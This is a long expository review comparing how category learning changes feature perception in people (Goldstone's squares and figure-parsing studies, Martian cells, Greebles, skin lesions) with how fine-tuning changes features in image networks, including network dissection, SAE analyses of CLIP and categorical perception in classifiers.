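Goldstone (1994) tested whether learning categories affects how well people can tell objects apart. He trained people to sort squares by size or brightness, then showed them pairs of squares and asked whether the two were the same. In one version, he chose four sizes so that each looked equally different from the next, and put the two smaller squares in one category and the two larger in the other.

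He measured performance with d′, a score that separates the ability to detect a difference from the habit of reporting one. In its simplest form:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is answering "different" when two squares differ, a false alarm is answering "different" when they are identical, and z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Someone with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, because they are no better at seeing differences but say "different" more readily.

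After training, people who had sorted by a dimension were better at detecting differences along it than people who had ignored it or had no training. They improved most at telling apart the two squares on either side of the category boundary, but also improved somewhat at telling apart squares within a category. In one case, people were worse than untrained people at detecting differences along the dimension they had learned to ignore.

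Schyns and colleagues caution that the squares may not have looked any different after training, because even a same–different judgement requires people to attend to the squares and remember them briefly. They add that people could perceive size and brightness before the experiment, so weighting these existing features differently would be enough to explain the results.

Goldstone and Steyvers looked for differentiation in *The Sensitization and Differentiation of Dimensions During Category Learning* (2001). They blended photographs of faces in different proportions to create dimensions that nobody could have learned before. If you plot these faces with the first dimension on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, a rule that uses only the first dimension is a vertical boundary, and a rule that uses only the second is a horizontal one. Switching between these rules therefore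 rotates the boundary by 90 degrees.

Goldstone and Steyvers found that people handled this switch unexpectedly well. If training only shifted attention, the switch should have been hard, because people had learned to attend to the wrong dimension. The researchers think the first task taught people to separate the two dimensions, which helps whichever one matters next. If so, the first task should help less when the boundary is rotated by 45 degrees, because the new rule mixes the dimensions people have just learned to separate.

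### Finding parts that were once diagnostic

People can often divide an object into parts in more than one way. They can see the letter X as two crossing lines or as a V touching an upside-down V. In the 1970s, Palmer measured how natural a part is by timing how quickly people confirmed that a figure contained it. His model predicted these times well from properties of the figure, such as the lengths of its lines and whether they were connected, without taking account of what the viewer had learned.

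Pevtzow and Goldstone (1994, *Categorization and the Parsing of Objects*) tested whether learning also affects how people divide objects into parts. They trained 45 students to sort figures made of lines between dots on a 3 by 3 grid. Four of the figures combined parts from two pairs (A and B, and A′ and B′). Each part was three connected lines.

| | Contains A′ | Contains B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Contains A | Figure 1 | Figure 2 |
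| Contains B | Figure 3 | Figure 4 |

One group learned to sort these figures by row, which made parts A and B diagnostic, and the other learned to sort them by column, which made A′ and B′ diagnostic. Both groups also learned the same third category of four other figures. Each figure appeared with an extra line in a random place, which made it harder to memorise whole pictures. Students had to sort 90% of figures correctly over 24 trials before taking the test, and they alternated between sorting and testing three times.

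In the test, students saw a new figure that combined one of the four parts with three other connected lines. After one second, a possible part appeared beside it, and students decided as quickly as they could whether the figure contained that part. When the possible part was one of the four from training, they answered faster if the figure contained a diagnostic part than if it contained a non-diagnostic one. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). In separate analyses, it was significant when the figure contained the part they were looking for, but not when it didn't.

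Because the two groups learned different sorting rules, differences between the parts themselves can't explain the result. Suppose students normally take 1.4 seconds to find part A and 1.6 seconds to find part A′, and making a part diagnostic saves 0.1 seconds. Students who sort by row then need 1.3 seconds for A and 1.6 for A′, while students who sort by column need 1.4 and 1.5. The diagnostic parts average 1.4 seconds and the non-diagnostic ones 1.5, so A's natural advantage cancels out and the remaining 0.1-second difference comes from training. Both groups also saw the same training figures, so exposure can't explain the difference either. Palmer's model predicts no difference between the groups, and Pevtzow and Goldstone conclude that it is incomplete.

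It is less clear that the students saw the figures differently. When the right answer was "present", the part in the figure was also the part they were looking for, so a tendency to say "present" to diagnostic parts would also have made them faster. Pevtzow and Goldstone found signs of this bias. The absent trials test perception better, because a diagnostic part in the figure should speed up the answer if it makes the figure easier to divide. Answers were slightly faster on those trials when the figure contained a diagnostic part, but the difference was not statistically significant.

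Goldstone later described the effect in *A Neural Network Model of Concept-influenced Segmentation* as a change in sensitivity rather than bias, because people also tended to be faster at "absent" judgements for diagnostic parts. In the 1994 results, students tended to be faster at "absent" judgements when the figure contained a diagnostic part. But they tended to be slower when they were looking for a diagnostic part that wasn't there, as one would expect from bias.

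### A network that sorts and then segments

Goldstone built his network, which dates from 2000, to show how sorting objects could change the way a viewer divides them. It has an input for each pixel of a 15 by 15 image, a small number of detectors, and one output unit per category. During category training, the activation of detector i for an image is:

Aᵢ = Σ IₕWᵢₕ + S Σ TⱼWⱼᵢ

The first sum covers all the pixels. Iₕ is the activation of pixel h and Wᵢₕ is the weight from that pixel to the detector, so this sum measures how well the image matches the detector. The second sum covers the categories. Tⱼ is 1 for the image's correct category and −1 for any other, and Wⱼᵢ is the weight from the detector to category j, so this sum is large for a detector that predicts the right category. S, which Goldstone set to 0.1, controls how much the second sum counts.

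Suppose two detectors match an image almost equally well, with first sums of 0.50 and 0.52. The detector with 0.50 has a weight of 0.8 to the correct category and −0.8 to the other, which adds 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.16 and raises its total to 0.66. The other detector has no connection to either category and stays at 0.52, so the more useful detector wins even though it matches the image slightly less well.

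The winning detector then moves each of its weights a tenth of the way towards the image. The losing detectors also move, but more slowly, so that none goes unused. These updates lead a detector to represent a diagnostic part. Suppose one detector keeps winning for figures 1 and 2. Both contain part A, so the weights for A's pixels keep rising. But only figure 1 contains A′ and only figure 2 contains B′, so the weights for those pixels rise for one figure and fall for the other. When Goldstone grouped the same kind of patterns by the other rule, the network developed detectors for the other pair of parts.

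The network divides a single figure into parts by receiving one pixel at a time, with detectors competing for each pixel instead of for whole images. This alone produced scattered groups of pixels that no person would see as parts, so Goldstone made pixels more likely to go to the same detector if they were close together or lay along the same line. He also added random noise, which decreased as the parts became more coherent.

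The network keeps its weights from category training during this second task, so a detector already tuned to part A has an advantage in the competition for A's pixels. Goldstone tested this on an ambiguous figure with 100 simulated learners for each sorting rule. After one rule, the network divided the figure into the previously relevant parts 70% of the time and into the other pair 20% of the time. After the other rule, the rates were 60% and 35%. He also tested 24 figures from the experiment with people, and the network produced the relevant parts more often than the irrelevant ones for 19 of them.

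The network shows that shared weights are enough to produce the effect, but not that people's brains work this way. Goldstone set the network to find exactly two parts in every figure. To predict response times, he also had to assume that people find a part faster when they are more likely to divide the figure that way. The influence also runs in only one direction, since how the network divides a figure doesn't affect how it sorts it.

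### The order of learning

In *Categorization creates functional features*, Schyns and Rodet (1997) taught two groups of people the same categories in different orders. The objects were "Martian cells", computer-generated shapes containing several blobs. Every cell in category X contained a blob x, every cell in Y contained a blob y, and every cell in XY contained x and y joined together. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, while the other learned XY, then X, then Y.

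Both groups could classify ordinary members of all three categories, so everyone had noticed x and y. The groups differed on new cells that contained both blobs but kept them apart. People who had learned XY last put these cells in XY, while people who had learned it first put them in X or Y. Schyns and Rodet infer that the XY-last group saw the joined shape as x plus y, whereas the XY-first group saw it as a single unit, which the new cells lacked. Network simulations suggested the same features, {x, y} for the XY-last group and {xy, x, y} for the XY-first group.

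This is hard to explain by attentional weighting, because x and y were equally diagnostic in both groups. But it doesn't quite prove that one group had acquired a new unit, because people who learned XY first could still have seen two blobs and learned the rule that they must touch. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test whether seeing the joined shape makes people quicker to recognise x or y alone. It should if they break the shape into two blobs, but not if they perceive it as one unit.

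Schyns and Murphy asked people to outline the parts of "Martian rocks", lumpy three-dimensional objects with no obvious divisions. Before training, people disagreed about what the parts were. After they learned categories that depended on a few neighbouring lumps, they tended to outline those lumps as parts. These outlines often differed from those predicted by the minima rule, a theory that people divide shapes where the surface curves inwards most sharply. Outlining lets people choose any part, but it also gives them time to think about which parts were useful, so it doesn't measure perception alone.

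### Created or derived?

Many theories of perception assume a fixed set of features. Biederman's theory of object recognition, for example, builds every object from 36 geometric elements, and a model of letter recognition builds a capital A from two diagonal bars and a horizontal one. Schyns and colleagues argue that no fixed set can work for every task. Features as complex as bars work well for letters but poorly for telling ellipses apart. Pixels are simple enough to represent anything, but they miss important regularities such as symmetry.

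They therefore distinguish fixed-space learning, in which people can tell the new categories apart with features they already have, from flexible-space learning, in which they have to create a new feature to do so. In 1994, Schyns and Rodet had tried to show the difference with a category XYZ, whose members contained three joined blobs. People who had learned X and Y separately could recognise XYZ by x and y together. People who had learned X and then XY already used that combination to recognise XY, so they needed a new feature, z.

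If this explanation is right, the people who had to create z should have been better at telling XY from XYZ. Yet the article reports that only the other group told them apart. This may be an error in the summary, but the result as printed is evidence against the explanation.

Schyns and colleagues admit that feature creation is hard to prove, because a feature that doesn't exist has the same effect on behaviour as one with an attentional weight of zero. Their main argument is that without feature creation, people would need an implausibly large stock of features in advance, most of which they would never use. For example, suppose an outline has 20 bumps and a part can be any run of neighbouring bumps. A run can start at any of the 20 bumps and include between 1 and 19 of them, which gives 20 × 19 = 380 possible parts for one object.

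In a commentary published with the article, Palmeri replied that implausibility is a weak argument. Psychologists had once thought it implausible that people store individual examples of a category in memory, yet models based on this idea became some of the most successful in the field. He also thought that adjusting weights over a large set of features was a simple mechanism that researchers understood, while nobody had specified how the brain would create new features.

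Latimer (1998) argued in *New features for old* that nobody can tell whether a feature is new without first stating what the old ones are. For instance, whether a letter's symmetry can be derived from its parts depends on whether the description of those parts includes their positions. Whether a feature is basic or derived also depends on the theory of vision. Curvature is basic if the brain has special detectors for curves, but derived if the brain registers a curve through a group of cells that each respond to a short straight line touching it. Latimer thought the evidence favoured the second theory. He suggested that the brain may switch to a better way of dividing objects into parts and derive the features it needs from those parts, rather than create new features.

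In *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) asked what it would mean for a feature not to be derivable from existing ones. If it means that the brain can't compute the feature from earlier signals at all, the claim is absurd, because the brain has nothing else to compute it from. It could also mean that the feature is not a weighted sum of existing ones. Schyns and colleagues give an example in which the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one category and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other. Suppose a weighted sum of the two inputs, with weights u and v, had to exceed a threshold t for the second category only. Then:

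u > t, v > t, 0 ≤ t, u + v ≤ t

The first two conditions imply that u + v is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, since t is not negative. This contradicts the last condition. Adding a third input that is 1 whenever the other two are equal solves the problem, because that input alone separates the categories. Artificial neural networks routinely learn such combinations, so Hummel and Kellman call this version of the claim interesting but "not earth-shattering".

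Hummel and Kellman are most interested in the version that concerns abstract properties such as squareness. The visual system must compute squareness from activity in the retina, but no list of retinal patterns defines it, because a pattern not on the list could also be a square. Finding that learning categories helps people discover such properties would be important. Hummel and Kellman say that nobody had shown how this happens and that the article's theory was too vague to explain it.

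In their reply, *Ways of featuring in object categorization*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) distinguish two ways for a feature to be new. In chunking, people combine features they already have, as when someone comes to see a vertical and a horizontal bar as a single T. In imprinting, a feature comes directly from the visual input, without using earlier features. They compare the input to dough. If someone presses a teddy bear into it, the shape of the whole bear can become a feature before anyone has divided it into arms and legs. On this view, pixels are the material from which people form features, not features themselves. General constraints, such as a preference for smooth and closed outlines, determine which shapes people form most easily.

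They offer this as only a partial answer to Hummel and Kellman. It also depends partly on what counts as a feature. If pixels are not features, anything people learn directly from pixels is a new feature by definition. Someone who believes in a fixed stock of features could describe the same learning as finding new weights for old features. Goldstone's network fits both descriptions equally well, because before training it has no detector for part A, and after training it has one made entirely of weights on pixels. Dawson (2002), in *Feature development, object concepts, and the scope slip*, also argued that the two sides could be reconciled, because a mind can learn to detect new features even if its basic architecture is fixed.

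The reply is more useful where it proposes behavioural tests. If several parts have become one unit, people should respond to the whole faster than their responses to the parts would predict, and recognising the whole need not make them quicker to recognise a part. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from experiments with Greebles, artificial creatures that share the same arrangement of parts. In another commentary, Williams, Gauthier and Tarr describe how people learned to name up to 20 Greebles over ten one-hour sessions. Their responses kept getting faster even after they had stopped making mistakes. Trained people, but not beginners, were also worse at recognising one part when other parts had moved slightly. This suggests they had come to see the parts as a single configuration.

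The Greebles also raise a problem for the idea that people create features only when their existing ones are inadequate. Beginners could already tell Greebles apart, yet their perception kept changing. Schyns and colleagues accept in their reply that the set of features people use should keep evolving. Perruchet and Vinter also objected to the theory's claim that the need to categorise drives feature creation. In their research, people who studied strings of letters learned which letters belonged together without anyone telling them about categories. Perruchet and Vinter suggest that people first divide the strings more or less at random, then remember the groups that keep recurring and forget the rest.

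### Learners, non-learners and skin lesions

Later studies have mostly asked people how similar objects look before and after they learn to categorise them. In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) used black-and-white textures that were made of tiny patterns and hard to describe in words. Everyone had 400 training trials with feedback, but only some people learned the two categories. In the second of two experiments, 18 people who learned during training rated textures from different categories 1.8 points more different afterwards, on a scale of 1 to 9. For the 15 who failed to learn, the increase was 0.8 points and not statistically significant.

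This comparison helps rule out mere exposure as the explanation, because both groups saw the same number of textures. But people were not randomly assigned to learn or fail, and those who learned saw the categories as more different even before training. The way they saw the textures may therefore have partly caused their success, rather than resulted from it.

Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, to check whether learners had merely changed their answers because the textures now had different names. In learners, training reduced the N1, a response over the back of the head about 150 to 220 milliseconds after an image appears, and increased a later response. Researchers usually associate the N1 with perception and the later response with decisions. Non-learners showed no significant change in either. In the first experiment, however, the change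 in the N1 did not differ significantly between the groups, so the case for an early change depends more on the second experiment.

*Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain of skin lesion diagnosis* (Jacoby and Kellman, 2026) tested whether such effects also occur with real categories. Students with no medical background learned to recognise ten types of skin lesion, including warts and several cancers. In each of 500 trials, they saw two images and chose the one that matched a given name. The analysis covered 31 students, whose accuracy on new images rose from 17% to 73%. On a scale of 1 to 9, their average similarity rating for two lesions of the same type rose from 5.57 to 6.23, while their average for two lesions of different types fell from 4.24 to 3.97.

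Some of the types have similar names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If students had based their ratings on names, their similarity ratings for these pairs should have risen. Instead, those ratings fell by 0.25 points, almost as much as the 0.27-point fall for other pairs. This is good evidence against a simple effect of names, although students may have paid attention only to the words that differed.

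The average increase within types came from only five of the ten. Similarity among haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels), for example, rose by 2.21 points. Members of the other five types stayed equally similar or became slightly less so. Students tended to be best at classifying the types whose members had come to look more alike. But the study had no control group that saw the images without learning the names, and Jacoby and Kellman excluded three students who had not learned enough, so the study can't separate the effects of learning from those of exposure, which the 2019 experiment tried to do.

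Jacoby and Kellman regard the changes as perceptual, but they also consider them consistent with selective reweighting of existing information. Similarity ratings can't settle whether people have created features, because reweighting existing ones can also change the ratings. Suppose two lesions differ by 4 units in colour and 1 unit in border shape. If both properties have a weight of 1, the total difference is 5. If training lowers the weight of colour to 0.5 and raises that of border shape to 1.5, the difference falls to 3.5. The lesions now look more alike, although the viewer still divides them into the same two properties. Researchers could test whether training changed the parts students saw by asking them to outline the lesions' parts before and after, as Schyns and Murphy did with Martian rocks, or by timing how quickly they find a diagnostic part.

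## Category training in image networks compared with perceptual learning

Networks that sort images learn from much the same feedback as people in category experiments. They process an image, produce an answer and then receive the correct category. Researchers can list a network's features before and after training, which psychologists cannot do with a person's. Networks therefore offer a more direct test of whether learning categories creates new features or reweights old ones.

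### Units that changed their concept

Zhou, Bau and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They studied AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and labelled single units rather than directions. For each unit, they found the parts of images where it was most active and compared them with regions already labelled with concepts such as "dog" or "road". They scored each concept by dividing the area inside both regions by the area inside at least one, then gave the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept.

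They then took a network trained to classify objects and retrained it on photographs of scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their concept. When they retrained a scene network on objects, 135 units (53%) did. One unit in the object network switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Two others switched from dogs to horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures.

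Most of the 117 units that changed in the object network switched to a visually similar concept. The old and new concepts shared a shape for 47 units, a texture for 31 and a colour for 18. Another 13 changed to a similar type of object, and only 8 to something with no clear connection. The waterfall unit's intermediate labels included "white" and "crystalline". It may have responded to pale, irregular patches throughout, with small weight changes altering which concept fitted best. If so, the change was less drastic than the labels suggest.

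The 54% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because labels also change during ordinary training. In one scene network, two units that detected roads early in training later detected cars and airplanes. A control network that continued training on objects for equally long would show how many labels change without any new categories. Labels can also be wrong. In a test with human raters, 71% of votes accepted the automatic labels for this layer, compared with 91% for labels people had written.

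A unit can lose a concept that the layer still represents through a combination of units. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated all 256 coordinates of the layer, the number of different concepts that matched single units fell by 80%. Undoing the rotation in the later layers leaves the network's answers exactly the same. The fine-tuning experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning reassigns many units, but not how many features it adds or removes.

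### How training can distort good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues measured the harm from such changes by comparing two ways of adapting a pretrained image network to new categories. Linear probing trains only a new final layer, while full fine-tuning trains every layer. Averaged over ten pairs of datasets, full fine-tuning was 85% accurate and linear probing 83% on new images similar to the training images, but on images of the same categories from a different source, full fine-tuning was 59% accurate and linear probing 66%.

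A tiny network shows why this can happen. Suppose it computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a final weight v. For one training example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to bⱼ is:

2 × (prediction − target) × v × xⱼ

If x₂ is zero in every training example, b₂ never changes. Suppose the right answer is 4x₁ + 4x₂, and v, b₁ and b₂ all start at 1. The pretrained feature then has the right direction and only its scale is wrong. Linear probing raises v to 4, which makes the network correct on every input. Full fine-tuning raises both v and b₁ to 2, because they start equal and receive equal updates. The network now computes 2 × (2x₁ + x₂), or 4x₁ + 2x₂. This is correct on every training example, but on the input (0,1) it gives 2 instead of 4. The feature's direction has rotated by 18 degrees, from (1,1) to (2,1), although the task didn't require any rotation.

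Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where full fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training images more than those of other images. When they trained the new final layer first and then the whole network, the features changed 10 to 100 times less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was also about 1 percentage point higher on images like the training images and 10 points higher on different ones. In the tiny network, setting v to 4 first leaves no error for b₁ to correct.

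Some of the change from fine-tuning is therefore a side effect of starting with a poor final layer. Chat training usually keeps the language model's existing final layer, so this effect is probably weaker there. Chat training may still change features most on the kind of input it uses, so an old interpretability map could remain accurate on ordinary web text but become inaccurate on conversations.

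### New concepts or new links to categories

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether an adapted network recognises new concepts or connects old concepts to categories in a new way. They studied CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with a vector for each possible category name. They trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, then adapted the model with MaPLe. MaPLe freezes all of CLIP's weights and trains a few extra tokens, which the model processes along with each image and category name.

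Lim and colleagues ranked the latents for each category by how many parts of the images they were active on. They then counted the latents that ranked high both before and after adaptation, those that dropped from high to low, and those that rose from low to high. The table gives normalised averages per category for four of their eleven datasets, so only the relative sizes of the counts matter.

| Dataset | High before and after | Dropped | Rose | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
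|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Everyday objects | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Flowers are the most striking case, because accuracy rose by 32 points while the leading latents hardly changed. In nine of the eleven datasets, fewer than 0.25 latents rose on average. The exceptions were textures and satellite images, the latter probably being the furthest from the photographs CLIP learned from.

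Lim and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions that used only the leading latents of each category. With the same number of latents, the adapted model classified images more accurately than the original. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from new mappings between existing concepts and categories.

This result fits the reuse view, but the method made that outcome more likely. Because the weights were frozen, adaptation could only redirect what the network already computes. The SAE came from the original model, so it had no latents for new features. The extra tokens also changed the vectors for the category names, so part of the improvement may not involve the image half of the model. In people, the closest equivalent is attentional weighting.

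Lim and colleagues left full fine-tuning to future research, but Morelli and colleagues tested it in CLIP. Morelli and colleagues also compared the representations using a general similarity measure called CKA, and concluded that ordinary fine-tuning had changed them completely. Their penalised models kept most of the original active latents and were slightly more accurate than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. Full fine-tuning can therefore change features far more than the new task requires, as it did in the tiny network.

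### Why distances grow near a category boundary

In Goldstone's experiment with squares, people improved most at telling apart squares on opposite sides of the category boundary. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) argue in *Categorical Perception* that any efficient classifier with noisy activations should show the same effect.

Their argument starts from cross-entropy, the loss that most image classifiers minimise. In *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025), they show that this loss splits into two costs, plus a constant that training can't change. The decoding cost measures how badly the final layer uses the information it receives. The coding cost measures how much information about the category is missing from the activations before that layer. Suppose a stimulus varies along one relevant dimension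 x, and the layer has many units and little noise. The information lost to noise is then approximately:

coding cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how often stimulus x occurs. F_code(x) measures how sensitive the activations are to a small change in x, compared with the noise. F_cat(x) measures how sensitive the category is to the same change:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

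P(y|x) is the probability that stimulus x belongs to category y, P′(y|x) is how fast that probability changes with x, and the sum covers all categories. If there are two categories and the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve with a steepness of 1, F_cat is P(1 − P). It is 0.25 at the boundary, where P is 0.5, and about 0.01 deep inside a category, where P is 0.99.

If a network can't be very sensitive everywhere, it should be most sensitive where F_cat is large. For example, if half the stimuli lie at the boundary and half deep inside a category, and the two values of F_code must add up to 10, an even split gives a coding cost of 0.013. The best split, about 8.3 at the boundary and 1.7 inside, lowers it to 0.009. For two nearby stimuli, d′ equals the difference between them multiplied by √F_code, so with the best split, the same difference gives a d′ about 2.2 times higher at the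 boundary than inside the category. A different limit on sensitivity would give a different ratio, but Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect F_code to increase with F_cat in any case. They also found that F_cat peaks slightly to one side of the boundary when one category is more spread out than the other.

To test this in networks, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made series of images that changed gradually from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. As a substitute for F_code, they measured the cosine distance between the activations for neighbouring images. These distances were roughly equal along the series before training, but had a clear peak at the boundary between the two digits afterwards. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) calculated the sensitivity itself along a series from 4 to 9, averaged over ten networks, and also found a peak there.

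The effect grew stronger in later layers. In a network trained to tell cats from dogs, the last hidden layer barely distinguished images within a category but sharply distinguished images on opposite sides of the category boundary. The first convolutional layers were not most sensitive at the boundary, and their activations changed most when the dog's tongue stuck out. In VGG16, a much deeper network with a thousand categories, the first layers separated the categories barely better than an untrained network's first layers did, while the last two hidden layers separated them best.

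The distance between activations can increase without a new feature. Suppose a unit's activity rises gradually from 0 to 1 as a 4 turns into a 9, and training makes it rise steeply in the middle and stay almost level elsewhere. The activations now differ more near the boundary, although the direction is the same. By the definitions used for language models, this is feature drift. A new feature active only near the boundary would also increase the distances there.

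The explanation also depends on noise. Brains are always noisy, but artificial networks usually have noise only during training, for example from dropout, which switches off random units. Without noise, a network could in principle distinguish two activations that differ only slightly, so expanding distances is less necessary.

### Retuned neurons or a different readout

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about where practice changes the visual system. Each neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first visual area of the cortex, responds to a small part of the visual field, and responds most strongly to lines at a particular angle. Practice makes people better at judging angles. On the retuning account, this happens because these early neurons become more sensitive to the relevant differences. Dosher and Lu have defended a reweighting account since 1998, in which the early neurons can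 stay the same while later stages give more weight to the most useful ones.

Behaviour alone may not distinguish a change in the neurons from a change in how a later stage uses their responses. Suppose neuron A responds with 10 spikes to one line and 12 to another, neuron B responds with 10 to both, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. If a later stage adds the two neurons' responses, the totals for the two lines differ by 2 and the noise is 2.83, so d′, the difference divided by the noise, is about 0.7. If the later stage ignores B, d′ rises to 1 without any change in the neurons. If the later stage still adds both responses but A is retuned to respond with 10 and 12.83, d′ also rises to 1. Distinguishing these changes would require a recording from A.

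Training often improved people's judgements only at the trained location in the visual field. This once seemed to favour retuning of neurons that respond to a single location, but reweighting can also explain it if the later stage learns separate weights for the neurons at each location. *Understanding the Impact of Differentiation and Unitization on the Perceptual Features Learned* (Hendrickson, 2015) describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues that weakens the evidence for retuning further. People were trained to judge contrast at one location and the alignment of lines at another. Their learning then transferred almost perfectly to trained locations but not to new ones, which is hard to explain if learning consists only of changes to neurons that respond to one location.

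Recordings from monkeys haven't settled whether perceptual learning changes neurons in early visual areas. In 2001, Schoups and colleagues reported that practice at judging angles made some neurons in the primary visual cortex more sensitive to small differences around the trained angle. A year later, Ghose, Yang and Maunsell reported little change in early visual areas after similar training. Even where early neurons change, the effect may be too small to explain the monkeys' improvement at the task.

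Category learning is more clearly linked to later visual areas. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues cite Sigala and Logothetis's finding that neurons in a late visual area of monkeys could become selective for the dimensions that distinguished the categories. They also describe a brain-imaging study by Folstein's team, who taught people to categorise cars and then asked only whether two cars had appeared in the same place. Activity still changed when the cars differed on the dimension that had mattered for the categories. Some of that change was in a visual area earlier than those usually associated with recognising objects, though not in the primary visual cortex.

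Researchers can use deep networks to study this dispute because they can inspect every layer. In 2018, Wenliang and Seitz took a network pretrained to recognise objects and trained it to judge the angles of striped patterns. When the task required finer judgements, more of the change occurred in the lower layers, and the learning was more specific to the trained patterns. This result suggests that the retuning and reweighting accounts may both be right, for different tasks. It shows where changes help most, but because every layer of the network was free to change, it doesn't show where the brain can make them.

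Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's two costs closely match the two accounts. Reweighting a final readout lowers the decoding cost, and retuning earlier units lowers the coding cost. A better readout can't restore information lost to noise, so if practice improves someone's performance beyond what the best possible readout of the early neurons could achieve, some of those neurons must have changed. In the example with neurons A and B, the best possible readout achieves a d′ of 1.

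### What networks and people have in common

Image networks and brains are most similar in where learning occurs. Category training mostly changes late layers in networks, and in people and monkeys it clearly affects late visual areas. The mechanisms may still differ. The image networks described above pass signals in one direction, while the brain also sends signals back to earlier areas. A change in activity in a person's early visual areas could therefore come from attention rather than a lasting change in the neurons there.

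Networks provide some evidence that psychologists can't get about whether training creates new features or reweights existing ones. Researchers can check whether a direction existed before training, as Lim and colleagues did indirectly with their fixed dictionary. So far, most of the evidence from image networks suggests that training can work without creating new features.

The problem of definition remains in networks because, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point out, the same activations allow more than one description. For a series of images from 4 to 9, researchers can say that the underlying feature changes in equal steps and neurons respond more sharply near the boundary, or that the feature itself is stretched near the boundary and neurons respond evenly to it. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't show which is right. Psychologists face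 a similar choice in defining differentiation. Hendrickson says it adjusts existing features without changing the set, whereas Goldstone's 1998 review also counts separating two dimensions that people used to perceive together, which comes closer to changing the set.

The evidence for merged parts is much better in people, especially from the experiments with Greebles, than in image networks. None of the image studies above looked for merged parts, and an SAE could easily miss them. To test for merging, researchers could remove each part from an image separately and then remove both. If the network treats the parts as one unit, removing either should hurt its performance almost as much as removing both.

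Old features seem to survive fairly well in both networks and people. Infants can tell apart many speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish, but begin to lose this ability in their first year. Hendrickson cites evidence that adults can still learn new sound categories with a lot of practice, so the loss isn't always permanent. In networks, Kumar and colleagues found that features change less on inputs unlike the training data, and Jain and colleagues restored a suppressed ability in a language model with a little retraining. But relearning is only indirect evidence that old features survive, because someone who learns an unfamiliar sound quickly may be using an old feature or building a new one from what remains.

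The comparison is difficult mainly because psychologists and interpretability researchers measure different things. Response times depend on every stage from seeing an image to pressing a key, so faster answers may come from a better readout or a bias rather than a change in perception. Directions in activation space describe one layer but don't show whether the network uses them. Discrimination along a gradually changing series of images is one of the few measures that work for both people and networks. Psychologists can measure d′ for neighbouring images, and researchers can measure the distance between the same images in each layer. If both measures peak at the category boundary after training, the network is a plausible model of the change in perception, though this agreement can't show whether people or the network have formed new features.

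Networks and people also differ in prior experience and amount of training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared trained networks with untrained ones that had random weights, whereas adults in a category experiment have been recognising objects for decades. A pretrained network is a closer match to these adults, but the amount of training still differs greatly. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues trained people for about 40 minutes, while the network that learned cats and dogs had a training set of up to 25,000 photographs. People may therefore rely more on quick changes, such as shifting attention, while a network's training is long enough to alter its features.

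The comparison is even looser for chat models. Training a language model to predict the next token also minimises cross-entropy, with tokens as the categories, so Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's argument might apply to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. But their formula assumes that a few underlying dimensions determine the category, a much stronger assumption for text than for a series of digits. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers and has no correct category for each token, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

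### One set of images, two groupings

In Pevtzow and Goldstone's experiment, both groups saw the same figures and differed only in how they sorted them. Most network studies lack this advantage. Zhou and colleagues changed both the images and the categories when they moved from objects to scenes, so some units may have changed because waterfalls became common, not because the network had to name scenes. Lim and colleagues used each dataset with a single set of categories, and Morelli and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP models all learned the same ImageNet categories.

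Goldstone's small network did follow the human experimental design, but it had only a few detectors, was not pretrained on images and had a built-in procedure for dividing figures into parts. The result therefore doesn't show what a large pretrained network would do.

Researchers could run the experiment on such a network with the tools they already use for language models. They would fine-tune two copies on the same images, one to sort the figures by row and the other by column, so that parts A and B are diagnostic for one copy and parts A′ and B′ for the other. A third copy would process the same images for an unrelated task, such as filling in missing regions, to measure the effect of exposure alone. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the features vary by chance.

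If training only reweights features, an SAE made for the original network should reconstruct all the copies equally well, and both copies should keep directions for all four parts. The sorting rule should affect only the strength of those directions or their effect on the answer. If training creates features, a dictionary trained on all the copies together should contain latents for a diagnostic part that appear under one rule but not the other, and no combination of a few old latents should reproduce them. These latents would also have to pass the checks that Minder and colleagues devised.

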